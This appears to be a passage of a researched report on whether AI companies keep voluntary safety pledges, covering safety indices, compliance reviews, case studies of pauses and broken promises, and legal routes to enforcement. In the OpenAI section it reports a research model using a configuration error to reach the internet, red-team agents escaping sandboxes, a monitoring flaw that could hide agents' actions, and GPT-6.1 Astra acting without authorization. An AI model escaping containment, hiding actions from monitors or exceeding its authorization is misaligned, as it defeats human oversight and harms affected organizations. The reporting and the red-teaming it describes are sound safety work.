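The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause. It cites Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and OpenAI's competitor clause. It also reports that Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta retreated from its own. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

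The four changes differ in seriousness. Anthropic removed a general promise to pause, whereas OpenAI kept its rule about halting development at the Critical level but added conditions under which it may lower its safeguards. None of the four necessarily violated the policy in force at the time. Changes are still worth tracking separately from compliance, because a company that deletes the promise that is hardest to keep can no longer break it, so its compliance score could rise as its policy gets weaker.

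The reviewers were not a neutral sample. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several panelists share its concerns. Another panelist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework in the Codex dispute. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their weights openly, since their customers decide which safety controls to add. These objections are a good reason to give little weight to the difference between a C and a D. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

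### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

One of the promises each company made at the Seoul summit was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. As of that March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from ten of the sixteen original signatories, counting a draft from xAI. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had not published one.

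The late companies did not catch up. When METR counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025, still only ten were from the original sixteen companies, a little under two thirds of that group. Mistral and Z.ai had none in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, which made them more than a year late on a promise that required only a document. The institute reports that companies without a framework still got some credit in that area for having signed safety commitments.

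Fewer companies pass a stricter test. In February 2025, the Midas Project published a tracker that compared each company's conduct with the separate parts of the Seoul promise. It showed that most of the sixteen companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not kept every part, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). METR's count includes Meta because it had published a framework, but Meta fails the Midas Project's test. Both results date from around the deadline and mainly concern what companies had written, so they provide little evidence of whether a company later obeyed its own framework.

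### What the scores cannot show

Wang and colleagues give companies no credit for work they don't disclose, although the companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company could protect its weights well and say nothing about it, perhaps because a detailed description would help a thief. The low scores on weight security may therefore reflect secrecy more than neglect. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the low scores on rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward only works if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on these rewards, and most of them probably had no such program for their AI systems.

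A company can also get more credit than it deserves. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues knew about the contradiction but had decided to credit any constructive step. The Future of Life Institute can also over-credit companies because it cannot verify what they report and has to assume it is true.

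Disclosure is also much easier to score than restraint. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a safety report, but they can't tell if it quietly cancelled a dangerous training run. Seven of the 30 White House indicators concern public reporting, and none measures whether a company held back a model, since the commitments did not require that. In the AI Safety Index, the three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. They may be better at disclosure, but a company can also improve that grade by publishing more without changing how it builds or releases anything.

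A high score does not show that a pledge changed a decision. OpenAI might have earned its 25 points without the commitments. To find out, researchers would have to score the same companies' conduct from before July 2023 and compare these companies with similar ones that never signed.

Companies may mostly keep the promises that are easy or profitable. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, and all sixteen had joined a forum on AI safety, which takes little effort. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models. This pattern is weak evidence, because companies also have the most reason to keep their actions on the more demanding commitments confidential.

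### How an outside reviewer could check

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that companies hire an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants already undergo similar reviews. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

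The company and the reviewer first have to agree on the scope of the compliance review. The reviewer checks whether the company did what its framework says, not whether the framework is good enough. The reviewer can work directly from the text or first turn it into a list of specific requirements. Making the list takes more work but would expose ambiguities early, such as the one behind the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

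A reviewer with minimal access sees only public statements and organization charts. One with more access can also read internal reports, interview staff, and inspect monitoring systems and code. The level of access also affects who should do the review. A large accounting firm knows how to run a review but may not understand a test for hacking ability, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing such a firm with a specialist in evaluating AI.

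The reviewer then gathers evidence and compares it with each requirement. If the framework requires a capability test before release, for instance, the reviewer would want to see the test's date and results, and evidence that the people who approved the release had read the results. Staff may be guarded in interviews, but research on audits in other fields suggests they sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to their superiors. Internal records could also show whether the framework had changed a decision. A reviewer who checks only compliance would have no reason to look for this, so the company would have to include it in the review's scope.

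Finally, the reviewer writes a report. The company can keep it private, acknowledge only that a review took place, or publish a summary and give the full findings to its board and selected officials. It also has to decide what to do about failures, which could include delaying a release until it has fixed them.

Homewood and colleagues describe reviews of varying strength. In the weakest, an accounting firm checks the framework against public documents and organization charts at a time that suits the company. The company then announces that the review happened and delays nothing. Such a review would be nearly worthless to outsiders, who could have read most of the documents themselves. In the stronger versions, the company commissions a review every year, opens its internal records, publishes at least the overall result, and delays some actions if it has failed in important areas.

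The company pays the reviewer's fees, which rise with the length of the work, and its managers, lawyers and interviewed staff give up time. Some of this burden is the same for a company of any size, so it is hardest on small developers. The fees are unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a company with Anthropic's computing budget.

The security risk is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who learns how a company protects its models could leak that information or store it carelessly. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open, and keeping the most sensitive papers in a supervised room. A reviewer's mistake can also give the public false confidence in the company.

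A company that volunteers for an outside review chooses and pays the reviewer, which creates a conflict of interest. The Future of Life Institute raised this concern about outside safety testers, some of whom Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay. Financial auditors have the same conflict, but securities law requires the audit and regulators supervise the auditors, whereas a company that volunteers for a review can decide not to have another.

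### Embedded evaluators

A yearly review covers decisions the company has already made, while an evaluator working inside the company could watch decisions as they happen. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could fill a gap that the AI Safety Index identified that summer. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" of a model, so any harm from that use could have happened before the testers finished. An evaluator inside the company could examine a model before staff began to rely on it, and could see whether managers followed the framework when under pressure to release.

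Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges are both voluntary, and announcing them does not by itself place evaluators inside either company. Outsiders could start to judge whether the companies have kept their pledges once they name the evaluators and say which models, meetings and records the evaluators can see. It also matters whether the evaluators can publish findings that the company dislikes. If the company can end the arrangement whenever it wants, evaluators may soften their criticism to keep their access.

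## What happened when a commitment stood in the way of a release or a contract?

Compliance scores mostly measure what companies disclose, so they are of little use for judging what a company does when keeping a promise would lose it money. That requires examining particular decisions to see what the company had promised, what it stood to lose by holding back, and what it did. It is harder to establish why the company acted as it did, because a company that holds back may be keeping its word, but it may also be reacting to an accident, giving in to a government or protecting its reputation.

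### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the general public. In the company's tests, the model had found thousands of serious, unreported software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to partners including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had a model as good, and offered them up to $100 million in free usage.

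No pledge required Anthropic to limit the release. It had rewritten its RSP six weeks earlier, and in *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) the company stated that the policy's requirements were not the reason for the limits. The old policy may have contributed indirectly, since it had given Anthropic a reason to build up the staff and tests that find dangerous abilities. But Anthropic could have released the model to everyone in April and still followed its policy.

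Anthropic made a real sacrifice by holding the model back, probably including much of its lead, as Amodei told Calvin. It also benefited, because its partners were large customers, several of them were investors in Anthropic, and the announcement brought it enormous publicity as the maker of a model too dangerous to sell. A company short of computing power might also have rationed such a large model for a while anyway.

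The danger itself is still the most likely explanation. A wave of break-ins after a public release would have harmed many people and Anthropic itself, and the company could see that without a written rule. It had also treated the problem as solvable within months with better safeguards, which made waiting much easier to accept than an open-ended pause. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against misuse.

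### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Early in 2026, the department demanded that its AI suppliers permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic accepted most military uses but insisted that the department not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

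Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company until 27 February to drop the limits. Amodei refused the day before the deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not adequately address AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a detailed picture of a person's life. The department answered that it had no plans for either use, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

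The refusal put far more than one contract at risk. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which pushes defense contractors to drop it too. The label is meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic told a court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

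On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks a measure while a case continues. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for making the dispute public, which the First Amendment forbids. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge. Judge Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from retaliation, but it did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or make the two limits legally binding on Anthropic, which remained free to drop them.

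Neither government pressure nor an accident can explain Anthropic's refusal, since all the pressure was to agree and there had been no accident. Nor had Anthropic promised the public that it would keep these limits forever. They were restrictions on customers, and Amodei wrote that the company's contracts with the department had never covered the two uses. Still, Anthropic had stated its position and would have had to abandon it in front of its staff, many of whom had joined because of the company's reputation for caution. That reputation also helped it commercially when Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, though nobody could have counted on this beforehand.

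OpenAI, a rough comparison, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February. It accepted the language on lawful use but said its contract nevertheless ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics doubted that those terms added much to existing law. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March and wrote that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation than they got. OpenAI was in much the same position as Anthropic and signed, which makes it harder to argue that Anthropic had no real choice.

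Anthropic refused the Pentagon two days after its new RSP, which dropped the general pledge to pause, took effect. Within one week, the same managers gave up a famous commitment and kept a less famous one at great expense. The refusal lost Anthropic customers but left it free to keep training better models. A pause would have stopped that training, and Anthropic's leaders believed their influence on the industry depended on staying at the frontier.

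### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026 is the best evidence in this group that a written rule affected a decision, though the break-in at Hugging Face had also given the company reason for caution. Its pause in September had a more obvious cause. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Models still in training can be more dangerous than the ones customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that they may not have finished safety training and that the company deliberately tests them.

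During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. They also found an exploitable flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by much of the web. OpenAI patched the weaknesses, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days.

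The length of the pause depended on when OpenAI judged its defenses to be good enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the groups had not verified this.

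A model's escape from its test environment explains the September pause so well that the Preparedness Framework adds very little to the explanation. Even a company with no framework would have had good reason to stop training until it found the security flaw, particularly after what had happened at OpenAI that summer. The framework could also have justified the pause, since it requires adequate safeguards for a Critical model like Astra, and safeguards are plainly not adequate if a model escapes.

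On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let a developer be cautious without losing ground to its rivals. Anthropic had described the same problem in February but, unlike OpenAI, had not yet carried out a pause.

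OpenAI also shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, a decision reported on 28 September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model sometimes did things it wasn't authorized to do in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision among the year's incidents and attributes it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

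The company tested a finished product, found a problem and didn't sell it, which is close to what the public might hope a safety framework would achieve. The framework may have played a part, because it calls for protection against misaligned models at High and Critical levels. The company may also have had commercial reasons. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product for business customers, and by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. Another escape, this time by a model on sale to the public, would have badly damaged the company.

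### The delay Anthropic announced in November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November announced a delay in training, described a pause in releases and mentioned an earlier restriction on internal use. Some of the coverage confused these measures. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a public release, but the six weeks apply to training.

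Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data) "by at least six weeks, from November to January", according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026). The company wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and it may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

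The pause in releases has no date. Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, because they were not good enough for more capable models. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei said the company had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

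It is unclear what counts as a new frontier model under Anthropic's pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its Mythos and Fable lines. If updates to existing lines do not count, the pause could leave much of the company's business unaffected.

No earlier promise explains these steps. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard for the next generation, so the standard was about as new as the delay. The RSP's remaining promises to delay were too narrow to clearly require these steps, and he presented them as voluntary. He also stated that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the training delay.

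The remaining possible motives are conviction, politics and reputation, which are hard to separate. Anthropic had critics to convince that autumn. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, was among the speakers. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Democrats had just won the House of Representatives after promising to make AI regulation a priority, and Anthropic had a bill to propose, so it had good reason to show that it would follow its own advice.

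Similar suspicion arose in September, when Amodei first called for a slower pace. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto listed several readings of Amodei's essay, including that it was a marketing ploy ahead of the company's share sale. He chose to take Amodei at his word, since one can find weaknesses in the proposal without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9 percent that day. A single day's price is poor evidence, though, because other news also moves it. Nolan mentions unconfirmed rumors that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

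Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, doubted that the delay would do much for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports modeling in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working while the training run is delayed. He was more impressed by an experiment Anthropic announced at the same time, in which it will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. He estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

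A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public false claim would tempt an insider to expose it. The staff moves are more convincing than either argument, because they take people off other work and are harder to explain as part of the normal cycle. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

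Anthropic has also begun to carry out its September pledge on embedded evaluators. METR, SecureBio (a nonprofit that works on biological risks) and the consulting firm Accenture now have people inside the company. METR has already used its access to publish an inconvenient estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Mowshowitz concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has provided the full "employee-like access" they promised. Both have trade secrets to protect, and he thinks they found real access expensive and annoying to arrange. In this small case, a pledge gave way to expense and inconvenience within three months, and the shortfall would have been hard to notice if nobody had kept track of the original wording.

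### The computing power OpenAI promised to safety research

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed OpenAI to devoting 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem over the next four years. It also invited researchers to apply for jobs on the team, so some of them presumably counted on the promise.

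Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Jeremy Kahn then reported, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Altman replied that Leike was right, and that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. OpenAI said its other research teams would continue the work.

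Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends on how the team's share was to be calculated, which the company never explained, according to Kahn's sources. The promise could have meant a fifth of the July 2023 total in each of the four years, 5 percent of that total a year, or very little at first and most of the share at the end. At 5 percent a year, the team should have received about 4 percent of the total by May 2024, ten months into the 48. If most of the share was due at the end, OpenAI owed the team almost nothing by then.

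OpenAI's four-year commitment runs until July 2027, and the company's computing power has grown so much that a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would now be a small part of the total. OpenAI could probably still meet the literal terms by counting safety research across all its teams, but only a published account would show whether it has. Literal compliance would be little comfort to the people who joined in 2023, who had reason to expect a large share of the company's resources while the work was urgent, under leaders who believed in it.

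The simplest explanation for the refusals is that chips were scarce, and any chip the team received was one product teams could not use. No accident or government order explains them. The pledge did not name anyone who could settle a dispute over chips in the team's favor. If a published account had stated the amount due each quarter, a refusal would at least have been visible. Instead, the public learned about the refusals only because employees left and talked about them.

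### Google's pledge not to build weapons

Google's pledge lasted longer. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published *AI at Google: our principles* (2018). He pledged that Google would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

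Google made its decision about Maven before it published its AI principles, so that decision is not evidence that the principles constrained it. A better test came that October, when Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications that parts of the contract required. The missing certifications alone might have lost it the bid. Still, Google publicly gave its principles as a reason for passing up a chance at billions of dollars, and its employees would have been quick to object if it had bid.

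On 4 February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed the list of things it would not do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, defended the change in *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work* (2025). They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on technology that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but it does not rule out weapons.

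Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company fired her in 2021, told Bloomberg that the change erased the work of many people inside and outside Google. She thought the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people directly. Human Rights Watch saw the change as proof that voluntary principles cannot replace law.

No single contract is known to have forced the change. In December 2025, the Pentagon put Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, a platform for its staff, but the old principles would also have allowed that kind of research and office work. The military AI market as a whole, however, had become more valuable. In 2018, it was a small business, and refusing weapons work had pleased the employees Google most wanted to keep. By 2025, the Pentagon was spending heavily on AI and Google's rivals were competing for the work. The pledge was still as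 clear and workable as before, but keeping it now meant giving up more revenue.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the company had promised | What holding back cost | What the company did | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Nothing that required a limited release | Revenue and part of a lead | Limited access, then released Fable 5 with safeguards in June | The danger found in tests |
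| Pentagon, February 2026 | Limits on customers' use, which it could change | A contract of up to $200 million and possibly billions in revenue | Refused | Its stated position, conviction and reputation |
| OpenAI's slowdown, August 2026 | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Delays to a flagship model | Held back some training | The framework, and the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | The same | 11 days of frontier training | Stopped, repaired its defenses and resumed | A model's escape |
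| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize risk | A planned release | Shelved it | Test results and fear of another incident |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Nothing that clearly required it | At least six weeks before pretraining, and some releases | Delayed training, paused releases and moved staff | Conviction, politics and reputation |
| Superalignment, 2023–24 | 20 percent of its 2023 computing power over four years | Chips that product teams wanted | Reportedly refused requests, then dissolved the team | Competition for chips |
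| Google and weapons, 2018–25 | No AI for weapons | A growing military market | Removed the pledge | Competition and a change in politics |

The companies in the table held back mostly when they had fresh evidence of danger and could see how the delay would end. They went ahead once they had finished a repair or improved a filter. The two promises that did not hold required a sacrifice that would continue for years and keep growing. Anthropic's pledge to pause was similar, because the company expected that meeting the next safeguards might take years. The Pentagon case is the exception, because Anthropic accepted an open-ended loss, though one that did not slow its research.

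A written commitment is the leading explanation in only one row, OpenAI's slowdown in August, and a break-in also helps explain that decision. In two of the other cases of restraint, the company held back even though no promise clearly required it to. Recent incidents and the length of the delay would have been better predictors of these decisions than the companies' policies.

The table can't show how often any of this happens, because it lists famous cases rather than a representative sample. Companies announce their sacrifices, while broken promises tend to come out when an employee leaves or a reporter compares two versions of a web page. The cases also aren't independent, since five of the eight date from April to November 2026, when every large AI company was under pressure over what its models had done.

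Cases of quiet compliance are also missing. If an engineer drops a plan because a safety framework forbids it, the company is unlikely to announce the decision and may not even record it. Karnofsky's account of how the old RSP got Anthropic to build its filters against biological weapons is a rare public example, and it came out only because he was explaining why the company had changed the policy. There may be many more such cases or very few.

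## Can a company be taken to court for breaking a safety pledge?

No court has ruled on OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research or on Google's promise not to build weapons. Neither promise was part of a contract, but US law can hold people to statements made outside a contract.

Suppose an AI company publishes this pledge: "We will not release a model above threshold X without safeguard Y." A year later, without announcing any change to the pledge, it releases a model that is plainly above X and lacks Y. Five kinds of legal claim might apply: breach of contract, promissory estoppel, breach of charitable trust, deceptive practices and securities fraud. All five were developed for other purposes, and none fits a promise to the general public very well.

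### Contract

To win a claim for breach of contract, a person must show that she and the company made an agreement, that each side gave or promised something in exchange, that the company broke its part, and that she lost something as a result. Only the parties and anyone they specifically meant to benefit can sue. Courts normally award money and rarely order a company to keep its promise.

A contract claim by members of the public would fail at the first step, because they gave the company nothing in exchange for the pledge. Northwest Airlines passengers sued after the airline gave their records to NASA for a security study, arguing that the privacy policy on its website ruled this out. In 2004, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim, ruling that broad statements of company policy generally don't create contracts. He also noted that the passengers did not claim to have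 read the policy.

A safety pledge would become enforceable if a business customer had it written into their contract with the company. But only that customer could enforce it, and they could choose to waive it.

Employees have a better argument than the public, since they work in exchange for what the company offers them, but a company can still withdraw a firm policy. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, promised its managers job security unless a change materially affected its business plan, then later dropped the policy. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court ruled that it could do so even though no such change had occurred. An employer may end an open-ended policy of this kind after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits employees have already earned. Under that rule, Anthropic could probably drop its pledge to pause, which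 had been in place for almost two and a half years. Its staff would have little basis for objecting to the notice, since drafts had circulated inside the company for months.

### Promissory estoppel

Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a promise that was not part of an exchange if someone reasonably relied on it. In California, the claimant must show that the company made a clear promise, that her reliance on it was reasonable and foreseeable, and that she suffered a loss as a result. The court may limit the award to what she lost by relying on the promise. The claim resembles the moral argument about reliance, but it requires a loss that a court can measure.

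In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a man had resigned from his job because another employer promised him one, and the new employer then withdrew the offer. A California appeals court held that he could seek the future wages he had lost by resigning. A safety researcher might make a similar claim if they left a secure job to join an AI company because a manager firmly assured them it would keep its safety pledge, and the company then broke it.

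The researcher's case is harder because the company did hire her. If it pays her more than her old employer did, she has lost no wages, and a court is unlikely to award damages for two years of work she now regrets. A person who campaigned for voluntary pledges instead of regulation would find it even harder to prove a loss. The company would also argue that it had the right to change the policy, but this argument is weaker against the researcher than against someone who only read the website, because the manager assured her personally.

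### Charitable trust

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The claimant must prove that the trust was intended and that the recipient used the property for something else. State attorneys general usually enforce these trusts. Donors and others can sue only in limited circumstances, for instance if a donor reserved the right to sue when making the gift. A court can remove those in charge, undo a transaction or order people to return money to the charity.

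A company's pledge to use a particular safeguard does not create a trust when nobody gave the company property on that condition, so an ordinary business could not be sued for breach of trust over it. If a charity raised donations by promising to build AI only with that safeguard, an attorney general could have a case.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for breach of charitable trust is the most important test so far of whether an AI company's founding statements bind it. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and said its goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, in which Microsoft invested.

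Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, for claims including breach of contract and promissory estoppel. He withdrew that lawsuit in June and filed a broader one in federal court in August. At the 2026 trial in Oakland, he argued that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that its leaders Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had aided the breach. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the company's restructuring. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* puts the sum at $150 billion.

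OpenAI answered that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit. It argued that Musk's donations came with no such commitment and that he himself had pushed for a for-profit company. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue over a charitable trust and two years to sue over unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Counting back from the federal filing, the cutoff was August 2021 for the charitable trust claim and August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim. International Business Times Australia's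 *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives these dates and a cutoff of November 2021 for the third claim. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023, but the jury found he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI because he sued too late. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) points out that the court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Only a ruling on the merits decides whether a defendant did anything wrong. A ruling on timing does not, and neither does a ruling on standing, which decides whether the person suing is entitled to bring the claim. Neither OpenAI nor its critics can cite the outcome as proof of whether the company's founding statements were binding.

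Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. If he wins, the case will most likely go back to the lower court, because no one has yet ruled on the merits. His company xAI has a separate trade secrets appeal before the same court.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could still bring his own charitable trust claim. State law gives him ten years to do so, and the verdict against Musk does not bind him. He stayed out of Musk's case, asking the judge in early 2025 to dismiss him from it, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Later that year he negotiated an agreement with OpenAI over its restructuring.

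Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. Someone who sues after the first small change may not have lost anything yet. If she waits until the promise is gone, the company can argue that she should have known earlier and that the time limit has passed. OpenAI moved away from its nonprofit origins over several years, and Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause over several revisions before dropping it.

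### Deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) 1983 policy, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

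Only the FTC can sue under section 5, so people who feel misled have to persuade the agency to act. It can order a company to stop the practice, and it often settles cases through a consent order, which binds the company for years. Recovering consumers' money became harder in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use one of its main legal tools for doing so.

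A voluntary pledge can lead to a binding obligation, as it did for Google. In 2011, the FTC charged the company with deceiving users about their privacy, partly for breaking its own privacy policy. Google settled by accepting a consent order. A year later, the agency charged it with violating that order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid $22.5 million. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, a Los Angeles Times column on Anthropic's share sale, cites both cases as a reason not to put much faith in a company's stated principles.

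The hypothetical pledge suits this route fairly well, because it is specific and the company broke it without telling anyone. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, though the company could answer that people who use a chatbot for homework don't choose it for its safeguards against biological weapons. The company could most easily have avoided liability by changing the pledge publicly before the release, so that nobody who bought the product afterwards was misled. Anthropic did this when it announced its new policy in February 2026.

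On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had not said whether it had found any violation of the law (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long. It asked for marketing materials as well as documents about safety incidents and safeguards, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

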